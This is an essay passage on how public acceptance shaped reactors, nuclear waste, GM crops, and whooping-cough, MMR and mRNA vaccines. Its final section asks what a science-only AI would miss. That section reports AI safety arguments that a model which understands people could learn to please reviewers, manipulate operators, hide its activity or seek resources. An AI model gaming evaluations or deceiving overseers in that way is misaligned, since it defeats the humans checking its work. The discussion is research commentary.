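Moderna's flu vaccine, mFLUSIVA, tested how regulators would treat the mRNA platform. The vaccine carries instructions for hemagglutinin, a protein on the surface of the flu virus. ConsumerAffairs' *FDA approves first mRNA flu vaccine for adults 50 and older* describes a trial that randomly assigned 40,805 adults aged 50 and over, in 11 countries, to receive either mFLUSIVA or a standard-dose flu vaccine. Researchers recorded 968 laboratory-confirmed cases of flu-like illness, and the risk was 26.6% lower in the mRNA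 group.

The 26.6% figure is mFLUSIVA's advantage over a standard flu vaccine, so its protection compared with no vaccine would be higher. If the standard vaccine prevented 40% of cases, mFLUSIVA would prevent about 56%. The absolute difference was small, because only 2% of the mFLUSIVA group and 2.8% of the standard group got flu. For every 1,000 people, the mRNA vaccine prevented 7 or 8 more illnesses but gave about 290 more people short-term reactions such as a sore arm, headache or tiredness. These reactions affected 76% of the mFLUSIVA group and 47% of the standard group, according to El Cronista's *If you’re 50 or older, there’s a new kind of flu shot* (2026). A healthy 52-year-old who completely trusted the new vaccine might still reasonably choose the older one.

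In February 2026 the FDA refused to review Moderna's application for its mRNA flu vaccine, objecting to the vaccine used for comparison. The objection had a sound technical basis, because American guidelines prefer stronger flu vaccines for people over 65. But the agency had earlier accepted the comparison, according to Dent (2026), in *FDA approves Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine after initially refusing to review it*. It reversed its refusal about two weeks later. In June, agency scientists still saw shortcomings in the data, according to Alvarado (2026), in *FDA staff scrutinizes evidence supporting Moderna’s flu vaccine*. Two days after that report, all nine members of the FDA's outside advisory panel voted in favour.

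The FDA approved mFLUSIVA on 5 August, on terms that closely follow the strength of the evidence. The agency gave ordinary approval for people aged 50 to 64, based on cases of illness. For people aged 65 and over, it relied mainly on a second trial, in which the vaccine produced more antibodies than a high-dose competitor, and it required Moderna to confirm the benefit in a further study. Moderna must also monitor deaths and certain heart and nerve conditions.

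The earlier refusal is harder to explain on technical grounds. The scientific evidence did not change between the refusal and the reversal two weeks later, and neither did public opinion, as far as any poll shows. Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner, and Vinay Prasad, its vaccine chief, were both forced out in 2026 amid disputes that included this application, according to The Straits Times' *US FDA approves first mRNA flu shot from Moderna* (2026).

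The vaccine was still not easy to get after approval. Private insurers must pay for vaccines that a CDC advisory committee recommends, but *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy* (Stobbe, 2026) reported that the recommendation process had stopped. A federal judge ruled in March that Health Secretary Kennedy had not followed the law when he replaced the committee's members, and the committee has not met since. Its next meeting date is February 2027, according to *Has a mRNA Influenza vaccine entered the NVICP?* (thevaccinecourt, 2026), a post on a blog about vaccine-injury law.

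As a result, a 63-year-old man with asthma paid $40 for the vaccine his doctor had recommended, according to IBTimes UK's *Americans Could Face Years of Paying Out of Pocket for New Vaccines* (2026). Private insurers might not have to cover it until 2028 or 2029. According to Money Talks News' *RFK Jr.’s Vaccine Panel Is Frozen*, Medicare, the public insurance for older people, covers flu vaccines by law and pays about $171 a dose for this one, compared with about $123 for the older high-dose vaccines. Some states also let pharmacists give only the vaccines the committee recommends. A legal dispute over committee appointments therefore limits who can use the vaccine, regardless of public opinion.

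Moderna also missed the period when American pharmacies and clinics order their flu vaccines, and analysts expect little revenue before late 2027. *FDA nod is just the first hurdle for Moderna’s potential blockbuster* (Pecci, 2026) names scepticism about mRNA and the timing of strain selection as further limits. Experts choose each autumn's flu strains in February because manufacturers that use eggs need the time. An mRNA manufacturer could choose later than its competitors and match the virus better, but only if regulators allow it.

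Moderna withdrew its American application for a combined flu and COVID-19 vaccine in 2025, after the FDA asked for more evidence on the flu component. European regulators approved the vaccine in 2026. The FDA's rules may change again. RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reported new testing standards for mRNA products in the same week that Kennedy named another acting commissioner.

### Cancer "therapy" instead of cancer "vaccine"

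Moderna and Merck are developing an mRNA treatment for people who have had surgery for melanoma, a skin cancer. A laboratory compares the DNA of the patient's tumour with that of healthy cells, and software picks up to 34 of the tumour's mutations that the immune system might recognise. The companies then make mRNA for that one patient. Like a vaccine, it teaches the immune system to recognise a target, but the patient already has the disease.

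The early results are good. MarketBeat's *Moderna Prepares Cancer Therapy Filing With Merck as Vaccine Growth Outlook Rises* reports that Stéphane Bancel, Moderna's chief executive, gave a hazard ratio of 0.58 for the product combined with Merck's drug Keytruda, compared with Keytruda alone, in a large trial. At any given time, patients on the combination were about 42% less likely to have their cancer return or to die. Bancel also gave a more favourable ratio of 0.51 for patients who actually received the product, but that comparison is less reliable because the patients who never got a dose may have differed from the rest.

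The companies used to call this a personalised cancer vaccine. Around 2023 they renamed it an "individualized neoantigen therapy", a neoantigen being a protein fragment that a tumour's mutations create. They may have chosen "therapy" because it is more accurate, since most people think of a vaccine as something that prevents disease, or to separate the product from COVID-19 vaccines, which many people had come to distrust, or both. The renaming came before Kennedy took office, so the federal cancellations can't have caused it, though they have made the new name more useful. The trade press hasn't adopted it consistently. Pecci (2026), in *mRNA cancer vaccines’ biggest barriers to market*, kept the old term and wrote that manufacturing is one of the main obstacles, which is unsurprising when every patient needs a separate product.

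Companies had reasons unrelated to public opinion for moving towards cancer treatment. BioNTech began as a cancer company, and Moderna was working on cancer before the pandemic. Moderna's revenue then fell from about $19 billion in 2022 to about $3 billion in 2024, as governments stopped buying COVID-19 vaccines in bulk and fewer people wanted boosters. Government policy further weakened the vaccine business. In January 2026 Bancel told Bloomberg that Moderna did not plan to start new late-stage vaccine trials, because opposition from American officials had made it hard to earn back the cost.

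Some of the work may move abroad. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) put China's share of the mRNA vaccines in clinical development at 46%, up from 15% five years earlier. The article blamed American policy, but much of that growth must have come before 2025, since new vaccines take years to reach trials.

### What a slower platform would mean in a pandemic

Moderna gave the first volunteer its COVID-19 vaccine 63 days after settling on the sequence, and the FDA authorised it about nine months later. Trials took up most of that time. Updating an existing vaccine is much quicker. The FDA asked manufacturers on 30 June 2022 to add new variants to their boosters and authorised the updated boosters on 31 August.

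Egg-based flu vaccines take about six months from the choice of strain to the first large deliveries. In 2009, American scientists identified a new pandemic flu virus in April. The first doses arrived in early October, and infections peaked later that month, before most people could get vaccinated. A severe bird flu might also kill the hens that lay the eggs.

Killed whole-virus vaccines don't have to be that slow. The Chinese company Sinovac began testing one against COVID-19 in April 2020, a month after Moderna's first injection, and China approved a similar one from Sinopharm that December. The harder problems were growing large amounts of a dangerous live virus safely and getting strong protection. Efficacy against illness was about 79% for Sinopharm's vaccine and about 51% for Sinovac's in a Brazilian trial.

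If 60% of people took a vaccine with 95% efficacy, it would directly protect 57% of the population. About 72% would have to take one with 79% efficacy to match that. One with 51% efficacy couldn't match it even if everybody took it. The comparison is rough because the efficacy figures come from trials in different countries and against different variants. Any delay would add to the loss, since COVID-19 killed more than 200,000 Americans in the three months after the FDA authorised the first vaccine.

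An older technology would have to win over many people who refuse mRNA to make up for this. There is some evidence on whether it would from the United States, where the FDA authorised Novavax's COVID-19 vaccine in July 2022. The vaccine uses a purified protein instead of mRNA, and officials hoped it would appeal to people who had so far refused vaccination. Americans took fewer than 100,000 doses in the following six months. Novavax might have done better in 2020, because by July 2022 most people who wanted a vaccine had already had one and many of the rest had caught COVID-19.

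## What the six cases share and where they differ

In all six cases, companies or officials changed a design, abandoned one or wrote new rules for it, at least partly because of what they thought the public would accept. The reasons and the costs varied a good deal:

| Case | Technical risk estimate | Public acceptance | Who acted | Design change | Technical cost | Did acceptance recover? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
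| Reactors | Fell in the US after Three Mile Island; little changed for German plants after Fukushima | Fell after each big accident | US regulator, Congress and utilities; German government | Backfits, then passive cooling; Germany closed its plants | Backfits averaging 28% of a plant's original cost; much thicker containment steel | In the US, yes, but most people still oppose a plant nearby |
| Waste repositories (France) | None for the sites when protests began; now a peak dose far below the legal limit | Local protest stopped work in 1990 | Prime minister, then Parliament | Disposal must be reversible for at least 100 years | Stronger packages and linings; tunnels stay open longer | Unclear; protests continue |
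| Transgenic crops (mainly Europe) | Steady for food safety | Fell in most of Western Europe after 1996 | Supermarkets, fast-food chains, EU governments | Pressure to remove antibiotic-resistance genes; sterile seed and an insect-resistant potato dropped | Slower breeding, more insecticide, loss of a way to contain genes | Partly in Britain, not in most of the EU |
| Gene-edited crops (EU) | Comparable to conventional crops where the DNA could be identical | Hardly measured; few people had heard of editing in 2019 | EU court, then legislators | Breeders can keep their edits within the limits for category 1 | Heavier rules for some useful traits | Unknown |
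| Childhood vaccines | Whooping cough: fever confirmed, lasting brain damage not. MMR: steady | Whooping-cough uptake collapsed in Britain and Japan; trust in MMR has slipped in the US | Governments and manufacturers | Acellular whooping-cough vaccine; no single MMR vaccines yet | Protection fades sooner | Whooping cough: yes, in Britain before the redesign |
| mRNA vaccines (US) | Rose when doctors found myocarditis, then fell | High uptake of first doses, low uptake of boosters, wide party gap | Health department | Federal money moved to killed whole-virus vaccines | Probably a slower response to a pandemic | Not in booster uptake |

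### How far acceptance moved apart from risk

Ranking the cases by the test in the first section takes some judgment because acceptance was not measured the same way in all of them. Pollsters measured opinion of GM food, while health agencies counted vaccinated children, and a ten-point fall in public support isn't equivalent to a ten-point fall in the vaccination rate.

In the first case, transgenic crops, food-safety assessors kept reaching the same verdict while public support for them fell in most of Western Europe. This evidence is limited because food safety is only part of the risk. But more than half of the fall in Greece, France and Britain had happened by 1999, when the British field trials that found less food for insects and birds in some transgenic crops began.

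Reactors come second. American support for nuclear power swung widely between 2010 and 2025, while most of the country's reactors stayed the same. But the accidents were real, so people who trusted reactors less afterwards had learned something. What they learned explains the falls in support better than the recoveries.

mRNA vaccines come third. The gap between the American parties opened before doctors had found myocarditis, but a gap between groups is weaker evidence than a change over time. The fall in booster uptake was partly sensible, and the Nordic countries' move away from Moderna's vaccine for young men followed the technical evidence closely.

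Whooping cough ranks fourth, even though uptake fell by 50 percentage points in Britain and 70 in Japan, the largest drops in any of the cases, because some of the side effects were real and the fear of brain damage was reasonable in 1974. It would rank near the top if judged by what geneticists found later, so its place depends on whether one uses the estimate of the risk that parents could have had then or the one we have now. MMR on its own would also rank higher than fourth for independence, since nobody had found new evidence of harm, but the share of Americans who call it safe has fallen by only eight points.

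Waste repositories and gene-edited crops come last because no one measured acceptance of either in the same way at two dates. When the French protests began, there was also no risk estimate to compare opinion with.

### Features that matter for what they suggest

People judged several of these features partly by what they suggested about the companies and officials responsible. Sterile seed would have kept inserted genes from spreading, but many farmers took it as proof that Monsanto wanted to control their planting. A duty to keep Cigéo reversible does not reduce a radiation dose that peaks in 710,000 years, but it shows residents that a later Parliament may disagree with this one.

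A feature meant to reassure people can work only if they notice it and believe in it. Few Europeans ever saw a GM crop on sale that lacked an antibiotic-resistance gene. StocaMine's design was reversible on paper, but its operators lost credibility when they couldn't easily get the waste back.

Such features can also make a later failure do more harm. Some reactor companies now describe their designs as "walkaway safe", meaning that nothing dangerous would happen if the operators left. The National Academies committee advises against the claim, because an accident at a reactor sold this way could damage public trust so badly that the industry would struggle to recover it. The committee also thinks the claim is unnecessary because engineers already design reactors to very high safety standards.

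### Decisions made in the public's name

The public rarely decided directly, though Austrians voted on the Zwentendorf reactor and two Swedish towns voted on a nuclear waste store. McDonald's and McCain rejected GM potatoes because they expected customers to object. The US health department cancelled mRNA projects when 16% of adults called the technology unsafe. British supermarkets didn't bring back GM tomato paste even after support for GM food had partly recovered. EU negotiators dropped food labels for gene-edited crops, although most Europeans who knew of the techniques had told Ipsos they wanted labels.

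Intermediaries can also lag behind the majority. Deep Isolation's *Nuclear Survey Finds Americans See Permanent Waste Disposal as a National Priority* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 1,000 American adults, 81% of whom thought a permanent way to dispose of the most radioactive waste should be a national priority. Much used fuel is still at reactor sites, and only 28% supported keeping it there for many more decades. These figures probably overstate how welcome a repository would be, because Deep Isolation develops disposal technology and people find it easier to support a national priority than a waste store near home.

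The same survey found that 68% trusted scientists and engineers to help the government choose a solution, while 37% trusted the government alone to make sound nuclear policy. The two questions aren't equivalent, but when a politician blames a decision on public distrust of science, some of that distrust may be of politicians.

Regulators and companies may also know of problems that most people haven't yet heard about. The ESRC Global Environmental Change Programme, a British research programme, recounts that researchers at Lancaster University predicted in 1995 that GM food would eventually face major problems with public acceptance. The researchers then helped organise three meetings with regulators, industry and environmental groups, and found that none of these groups had confidence in Britain's regulation of GM organisms.

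The prediction came a year before the tomato paste went on sale and three years before its sales collapsed. It isn't strong evidence that researchers can forecast acceptance, because a warning of trouble "sooner or later" is hard to get wrong, and the programme was describing work funded by its own research council. But the regulators had doubts too, and anyone who had asked them could have learned this.

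### Opinion turns faster than plants and laws

British uptake of the whooping-cough vaccine fell by 50 percentage points in about four years. American support for nuclear power took six years to fall from its peak to its lowest point, and nine more to recover. By the early 1980s, a reactor could take 14 years from decision to operation, and might then run for 60. If opinion kept completing a cycle every 15 years, it would go through about five cycles between the decision to build and the reactor's closure. One cycle is too few to establish a regular pattern, but a utility that chooses a design to suit this year's polls will probably open the reactor when public opinion is different.

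Laws can also outlast the opinions that produced them. The EU passed its 2001 directive on GMOs during its halt on approvals, and gene-edited plants will remain under those rules until July 2028. Germany's reactor closures are harder to undo. The 2022 energy crisis made the government reconsider its timetable, according to the National Academies committee, but the last three reactors still shut in April 2023.

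Some changes in attitude don't reverse. *Value Change and Technological Design* (Van Der Weij, Steinert and colleagues, 2023) points out that car designers at first concentrated on protecting drivers and passengers, and later had to give more weight to cyclists and pedestrians. While attitudes are changing, designers can't easily tell a lasting change of values from a temporary swing in opinion.

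### Whether redesign restored acceptance

Japan is the best evidence that redesigning a technology can restore public acceptance. The country introduced acellular whooping-cough vaccines in 1981, and uptake recovered. But 41 people had died of whooping cough in 1979, which must also have influenced parents. British uptake recovered after two large epidemics, with the old vaccine still in use. In the United States, more adults came to call childhood vaccines extremely important as measles returned, without any redesign of the MMR vaccine. The common factor in all three countries is the return of the disease.

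Other redesigns, such as Simplot's potato and the phasing out of marker genes, did little to increase acceptance. The National Academies committee describes the "engineer's myth", the belief that for any problem with a technology, some technical modification would change public attitudes to it. It concludes that communication strategies relying heavily on this belief, or on correcting public ignorance, have "failed comprehensively" in the nuclear industry. It cites no trial comparing such strategies with alternatives, but the timing of the recovery in American support fits its conclusion.

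Worry about energy probably did more to revive support for nuclear power. ecoAmerica's *Americans See Nuclear, Wind, and Solar as Key to Affordable Power* (2026), from a group that campaigns on climate change, reports that concern about health, safety and waste has generally eased since 2018, while cost remains a main concern. In its survey, 81% said using nuclear energy together with wind and solar was important for affordable electricity. Mentioning two popular sources in the question must have raised that figure, so it doesn't measure support for nuclear power alone.

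Bisconti Research (2026), a pollster with ties to the nuclear industry, found that the more seriously people take the country's energy problem, the more they favour nuclear power. The link could run the other way, since people who already like nuclear power may be readier to see an energy problem it could solve. The American Nuclear Society's *Recent surveys confirm high levels of U.S. nuclear support* reports another survey, in which 63% of people rated reliable and affordable electricity extremely important, the highest share for any consideration listed. Clean air followed with 61%, and nuclear power's value as a climate solution got 46%. Reactor safety was not among the seven considerations listed.

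Concern about energy security led France to build its reactors after the 1973 oil crisis and Belgium to extend the lives of some of its own after Russia invaded Ukraine. A change of government can lower trust without any change in a product, as Democrats' loss of trust in the CDC showed.

Redesign did more for the people who had to approve or sell a technology. Reversibility gave French deputies a form of deep disposal they could vote for, and American vaccine manufacturers faced fewer lawsuits. Price also matters to the public. The National Academies committee argues that people would accept reactors more easily if they proved affordable, so a safety feature that makes a plant more expensive may lose some of the support it was meant to gain.

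### Should designers follow public opinion?

One answer is that they shouldn't, because accommodating other people's mistakes leads to the drawbacks in the table: vaccine protection that fades sooner, extra insecticide, and perhaps a slower response to the next pandemic. Robert May, when he was the British government's chief scientific adviser, complained of "an erroneous expectation that life can be 'risk-free'". He blamed schools for teaching science as a set of facts instead of a process of weighing uncertain evidence. Giving way can also reinforce the mistake. A shopper who hears that legislators want marker genes out of crops may reasonably conclude that the genes are dangerous.

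Even if the public is wrong, a weaker design that people use can do more good than a better one they refuse, as the whooping-cough vaccines showed. Designers could instead try to change people's minds, but teaching more science may not help much. The National Academies committee cites research in which people with greater scientific literacy and numeracy were no more likely to accept the expert consensus, because they used their knowledge to defend views they already held.

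The sociologist Brian Wynne (2006), in *Public Engagement as a Means of Restoring Public Trust in Science*, rejects May's diagnosis and calls the demand for zero risk a myth with little evidence behind it. He lists nuclear power, radioactive waste, GM crops and the whooping-cough and MMR vaccines among the controversies that scientific institutions misread. He agrees that the public is often ignorant of the science, just as scientists are outside their own fields, but denies that this explains the opposition.

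His main example is nuclear power in the 1970s. Experts told the public that it was exaggerating the "real" risk, by which they meant deaths from the radiation that plants routinely release. Their estimate left out illness, environmental damage, uranium mining, waste, nuclear weapons and civil liberties. It also covered only one plant, when people were being asked to accept a whole programme. An opponent could therefore believe the estimate and still object to nuclear power.

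Wynne also cites interview studies in which people answered in their own words. They worried less about the risks scientists had described than about effects nobody had predicted. They typically didn't want the technology stopped. They wanted officials to admit that surprises were possible, to plan for them under institutions people could trust, and to let others debate what the technology was for and who was driving it. The late discovery of myocarditis shows that the worry about surprises was reasonable. Cigéo's reversibility is the kind of contingency plan they asked for, though many residents still doubt the people in charge of it.

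His account fits vaccines less well. He thinks people's concerns about MMR are mainly about how institutions promote it. But many American parents who skip or delay vaccines hold a false belief about harm, that vaccines cause autism. Distrust may have made those parents more likely to believe this, but officials who admitted uncertainty and opened up the debate would still have to correct it.

Wynne's best evidence that lay people can know things experts miss comes from sheep farming. In May 1986, rain washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the hills of Cumbria, in northern England. For *Misunderstood misunderstanding*, Wynne interviewed the farmers. Scientists had first told them there would be no effect. When the government banned sheep sales in June, the scientists said the ban would last three weeks. About 150 farms were still under restriction when he published the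 study in 1992. The scientists had relied on observations of alkaline clay, which binds caesium. In the acid peat of the hills, caesium stayed mobile and passed from the soil into the grass and back into the lambs.

The farmers knew nothing about caesium chemistry, but they knew their sheep. When scientists fenced in some of the sheep to test whether the mineral bentonite would reduce contamination, farmers warned that animals used to roaming the open hills would lose condition, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored the warning and later abandoned the experiment for the reason the farmers had given.

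Many farmers also suspected that some of the caesium came from the nearby Sellafield nuclear site, whose operators had been secretive about a reactor fire in 1957. Scientists insisted that the mixture of caesium isotopes pointed to Chernobyl. They later admitted that only about half of the caesium came from Chernobyl, and the rest from other sources, including weapons tests and the 1957 fire. The farmers had been partly right, though they had based their suspicion mostly on the authorities' past conduct and not on isotopes.

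This is one community with rare expertise in the subject, so it doesn't show that shoppers know something about marker genes that toxicologists don't. A parent in 1974 who saw a child have a seizure after an injection was right about the seizure but couldn't tell what caused it. A farmer who saved seed did know what sterile seed would do to next year's budget.

Sabine Roeser, in *Moral Emotions as Guide to Acceptable Risk*, makes a related argument that feelings about risk can draw attention to morally important features people would otherwise miss. Dread of a reactor might reflect the fact that its neighbours never chose it. But dread of the MMR vaccine can rest on a false belief, so a feeling is a reason to look for a moral problem but doesn't prove there is one.

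In *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability* (2016), the philosopher Behnam Taebi thinks that designers and governments need to know what people accept, but that this isn't enough. People have a right to know about risks that others impose on them and to have a say, although giving every individual a veto would make most engineering projects impossible. People also hold different values and know their own surroundings. Yet a community can accept a project for bad reasons or without the relevant facts.

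He cites a company in Louisiana that asked communities to nominate sites for a "chemical facility", which they did. A poll would have recorded acceptance, even though the company hadn't told the communities that the facility would enrich uranium, never gave them a quantified estimate of the risk, and consulted communities further away instead of those closest to the proposed sites.

Taebi's other example is a nuclear waste repository shared by several countries. Sharing would let them choose the best rock and leave fewer sites that people in the distant future might dig into by accident, which favours later generations. But one country has to take the others' waste, and a poorer one is more likely to agree for the money. The arrangement could be unjust even if that country's consent were real. The development money around Cigéo raises a milder version of the same question within one country.

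To combine the two kinds of judgment, Taebi proposes *wide reflective equilibrium*, a method from the philosopher John Rawls. One starts with people's considered judgments about particular cases, the principles that seem to lie behind them, and broader moral theories, then revises each in light of the others until they are consistent. In the case of a repository, a resident's objection could change a principle, and a principle could count against a resident's consent. Even so, the supporters and opponents who wrote to the Cigéo inquiry could each reach a consistent view this way and still disagree.

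## What an AI trained only on science would not know

Companies and officials in the six cases often misread the public, but they could at least ask people what they thought. Some AI safety researchers have proposed building advanced systems that know as little about people as possible. They worried that an AI that understood people well could deceive them, and did not have reactors or crops in mind.

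### Why leave people out?

Ramana Kumar of the AI company DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, made the argument in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). Much safety research relied on *human models*, meaning anything inside an AI that represents what people think, want or will do. Human wishes are hard to write down as a precise goal, so researchers hoped that AI systems would learn them from what people say, do and approve of.

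One objection to giving an AI models of humans is that they make its work harder to check. Suppose engineers test a system on made-up cities before letting it design a real city's transport network, and its designs look sensible. The designs may be good, or the system may have learned what reviewers like to see.

Suppose half of a system's designs are good and reviewers approve 90% of the good ones. If the system knows nothing about the reviewers, and they approve 10% of the bad designs, then 90% of the approved designs are good. If it has learned what impresses them, and they approve 60% of the bad designs, only 60% of the approved designs are good. Kumar and Garrabrant compared learning what impresses reviewers to studying past exam papers instead of the subject. Leaving out human models wouldn't remove the problem, because engineers who keep adjusting a system until its designs pass will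 also favour designs that fool them, though Kumar and Garrabrant expected this effect to be weaker.

They also thought that programming mistakes would be less dangerous in a system that knew little about people. A mistake that reversed the system's goal would probably do more harm if the goal was tied to human wishes than if it was abstract, such as solving puzzles. With little knowledge of people, a faulty system would also be less able to manipulate its operators or hide what it was doing. They worried, more speculatively, that a detailed model of a person might itself be able to suffer, and that modelling people might produce parts of the system with goals of their own. They thought the second was only slightly more likely with human models than without.

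*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a version of the idea called STEM AI, after science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in those fields and use transparency tools, which partly show what a model is computing, to check that it wasn't reasoning about anything else. Hubinger thought STEM AI could bring larger economic gains than any other form of advanced AI by solving problems such as protein folding or nanotechnology, and might cure major illnesses.

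An AI trained only on science might not be safe. If it were capable enough, it might come into conflict with people, because resources and influence help with almost any goal, including a scientific one. It could also create another system that considered more than science. And because it would know nothing about people, it couldn't help researchers make other AIs do what people want, so it might make powerful AI easier to build without making that AI any safer.

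### Where the idea stands in 2026

Kumar and Garrabrant expected an AI trained in a computer-generated world to be much less likely to learn about people than one trained on human text and video. Leading general-purpose models are trained the second way, and learn from web text full of reviews, arguments and opinions. Many of the newest scientific assistants use these models too, so they are not science-only AIs. IFP, an American think tank, describes some of these "scientific copilots", including Kosmos and Asta Agents, which summarise papers, analyse data and suggest hypotheses. Start-ups are connecting similar agents to automated laboratories.

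Narrow scientific systems come closer to being trained only on science. *Building an AI That Understands the Universe* (Tompa, 2026) describes two from Polymathic AI, a project supported by the Simons Foundation. Walrus learned from simulations and predicts how fluids and similar systems move, from merging stars to colonies of bacteria. AION-1 learned from telescope images and measurements of starlight, and can estimate a galaxy's distance and mass. In *Building an AI Polymath*, Ho (2026), who leads the project, complains that most scientific models still cover only one field and wants a single model for all the natural sciences. Even that model couldn't choose between reactor designs unless it also learned from engineering documents, which people write for other people.

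Developers could instead train a model on text and filter out what they don't want it to know. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried this with medicine. They used a classifier to label the medical *tokens* (words or parts of words) in the training text, then either skipped or hid those tokens during training. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, did no better than chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. On medical text, it performed like an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents was equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the computing power, a much smaller reduction.

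Other researchers have used filtering to keep models from learning more dangerous knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes removing documents related to biological threats, and *DETER* (2026) found that a filtered model was harder to retrain in a subject if developers had also suppressed that subject during the original training.

Human attitudes would probably be harder to remove from training data than medicine. Medical terms are fairly easy to recognise, but a remark about what customers will tolerate can turn up in a paper on almost anything. Rathi and Radford recall that an early language model, GPT-2, learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents. A science-only AI might learn something about people in the same way.

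### What it would have recommended in 1978, 1995 and 2019

Researchers could test a science-only AI by training one on the technical literature up to a given year and comparing its recommendations with what happened afterward. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a date-limited model trained on 54 billion tokens of old text, and *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists a family of models with a version for every year from 1999 to 2024. But date-limited models usually learn from much more than science, so a proper test would need one limited by both date and subject. The training text for Talkie, a model limited to works published before 1930, included newspapers and legal cases as well as scientific journals, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026).

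Prompting a modern model to answer as if it were 1978 would be cheaper, but such instructions don't reliably keep information about later events out of its answers. Until someone trains the right models, any answer is a guess based on what engineers knew at the time.

In 1978 a science-only AI would probably have recommended a large pressurised-water reactor with extra generators, pumps and fire protection. Utilities already knew how to build the basic design, and engineers had studied its accidents in more detail than those of any other design. The AI might have noticed that the small gas-cooled reactor at Jülich had been running for ten years, but the industry believed that large plants produced cheaper electricity. Its recommendation would have resembled the later design for Sizewell, which did well on calculated risk.

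A science-only AI would have missed the growing opposition to nuclear power, and it might also have misjudged the technical risk. Safety analysts of the time were already neglecting human factors, and an AI that did not know how people behave when alarms confuse them would have struggled to correct this. Engineers could give it an error rate for operators, but that rate depends on the operators' training and the layout of the control room, which are also part of the design.

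The 1995 test is about a potato that resists beetles. The system would probably have recommended something very like Monsanto's NewLeaf, with an antibiotic-resistance marker, because American regulators had accepted the marker a year earlier and leaving it out is laborious. *Less is more* (Yau and Stewart, 2013) reviews experiments in which researchers transformed potatoes without selecting for a marker and found the new gene in 0.2% to 4.5% of the shoots, depending on the bacterial strain. The recommendation would have been sound on the biology, since NewLeaf did reduce spraying. But the system couldn't have foreseen that fast-food chains would refuse the potato because they were worried about how their customers would react.

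In 2019, if someone had asked an AI trained only on science how to prepare for an unknown virus, it might well have recommended mRNA vaccines because manufacturers could change their target quickly. That would have been a good answer, even though no mRNA vaccine was licensed yet. The AI would have missed the gap between Republicans and Democrats in acceptance of these vaccines, but most people had never heard of them in 2019, so there was little opinion to learn about.

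By 2019, researchers knew that the acellular whooping cough vaccine wears off and may not prevent infection. An AI trained only on science and asked to prevent as many infections as possible might therefore have recommended going back to a good whole-cell vaccine for babies. It would have counted the extra fever as a day or two of mild illness. But parents had taken the fever as a sign of something much worse, and if enough of them refused the whole-cell vaccine again, it would protect fewer children than the acellular one does.

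The system might have worked out some of this from the vaccine uptake figures that epidemiologists publish, including those for the British collapse in the 1970s. Developers would have to decide whether those papers count as science. The papers contain facts needed to predict epidemics, but they would also teach the system something about people.

### Three gaps in its knowledge

The system would not know *today's acceptance limit*. In 1996 it would have offered Austria and Spain the same GM potato, although public support for GM food was three times as high in Spain. This gap is the easiest to describe because laws, sales figures and polls record much of the limit.

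The likely direction of the limit is harder to know. British polls and sales figures from 1996 would have suggested that GM food had a future there, but a company that relied on them would have been in trouble within three years. Science helps a little with forecasting, since an engineer can estimate how often a reactor accident will happen. But the engineer can't calculate whether governments will respond by closing reactors, as Germany did, or by adding pumps.

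The system would also not know which features of a technology carry meaning for people. It would recognize that sterile seed can keep genes from spreading, but it would have no reason to expect farmers to see the seed as a way to control them. If two disease-resistant apples were equally safe, it would have no reason to prefer one with a crab apple gene to one with a bacterial or animal gene, although Europeans surveyed in 2010 clearly preferred the crab apple gene.

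Polls can't easily fill this gap in advance, because a poll measures reactions to the products it describes, and a designer needs to know how people will react to a product that nobody has described yet. Someone who understands why farmers resented sterile seed could guess that they would also object to seed that grows but loses its valuable trait, while a system that knew only the share of farmers opposed to sterile seed could not.

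### Past attitudes hidden in technical documents

A science-only AI would still learn something about public attitudes, because technical documents contain the results of earlier disputes. Kumar and Garrabrant described the general problem, writing that even an abstract puzzle contains some information about its designer. Public preferences can be especially hard to recognise in technical literature because engineers have already turned them into methods, standards and design limits.

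Marker genes are a good example. Plant scientists have published many ways to produce GM crops without them, and Yau and Stewart give several reasons for doing so. The technical reasons are that there are few good markers, so a breeder who removes one can use it again, and that a plant may waste energy making a protein it no longer needs. The others are safety concerns and the hope that removing markers will help public acceptance, though Yau and Stewart found no evidence that food from transgenic crops had harmed people or animals. *Genetically Modified Plants* reports that the human gut already contains about a trillion kanamycin-resistant bacteria and that eating a tomato with the kanamycin-resistance marker would raise their frequency by about one part in 100 million.

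Some papers mention the public directly. *Screening for recombinants of Crambe abyssynica after transformation*, about an oilseed plant, explains that newer marker genes seem less risky but "still run the risk of being disliked by the public" because most come from microbes. Others are less clear about the public's role. *Development of marker-free transgenic pigeon pea (Cajanus cajan)* calls the marker an obstacle to "consumer-friendly" crops because bacteria could acquire the gene, which makes public acceptance look like a biological question.

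Filtering could make this worse, because a classifier trained to remove human attitudes would probably delete the sentence about what the public dislikes and keep the laboratory method that follows it. The training data would then show hundreds of scientists working hard to remove a gene but omit one of their main reasons. An AI trained on it could reasonably conclude that the gene was more dangerous than the evidence suggests.

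An AI trained only on science might also mistake legal limits for biological ones. Breeders will soon write papers about edits designed to stay within the EU's 20-nucleotide limit, though plants have no biological threshold at that length.

The rules on reactor containment mix public attitudes and physics more thoroughly. A containment building around a water-cooled reactor is meant to hold in radioactivity, and very little escaped at Three Mile Island. Designers of gas-cooled reactors argued that coated fuel particles would provide most of the containment. In 1989, members of a committee advising the US regulator discussed requiring a containment building for these reactors too. According to GCRA (1989), an association that promoted a gas-cooled reactor on behalf of utilities, one suggested benefit was that a "box" would be easy to explain to the public.

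GCRA replied that in the worst accident studied, the average dose over 30 days would be comparable to natural background radiation. It added that real containment buildings have valves, hatches and cooling systems, so calling them a simple box would invite criticism. It wrote that designers should follow technical assessments and not "speculation as to what the public will accept". GCRA wanted the reactor built and feared that a containment building might make it unviable. It also admitted that its results were preliminary. Weinberg's team had worried about what would happen if air reached the hot fuel, so safety was also part of the case for a stronger building.

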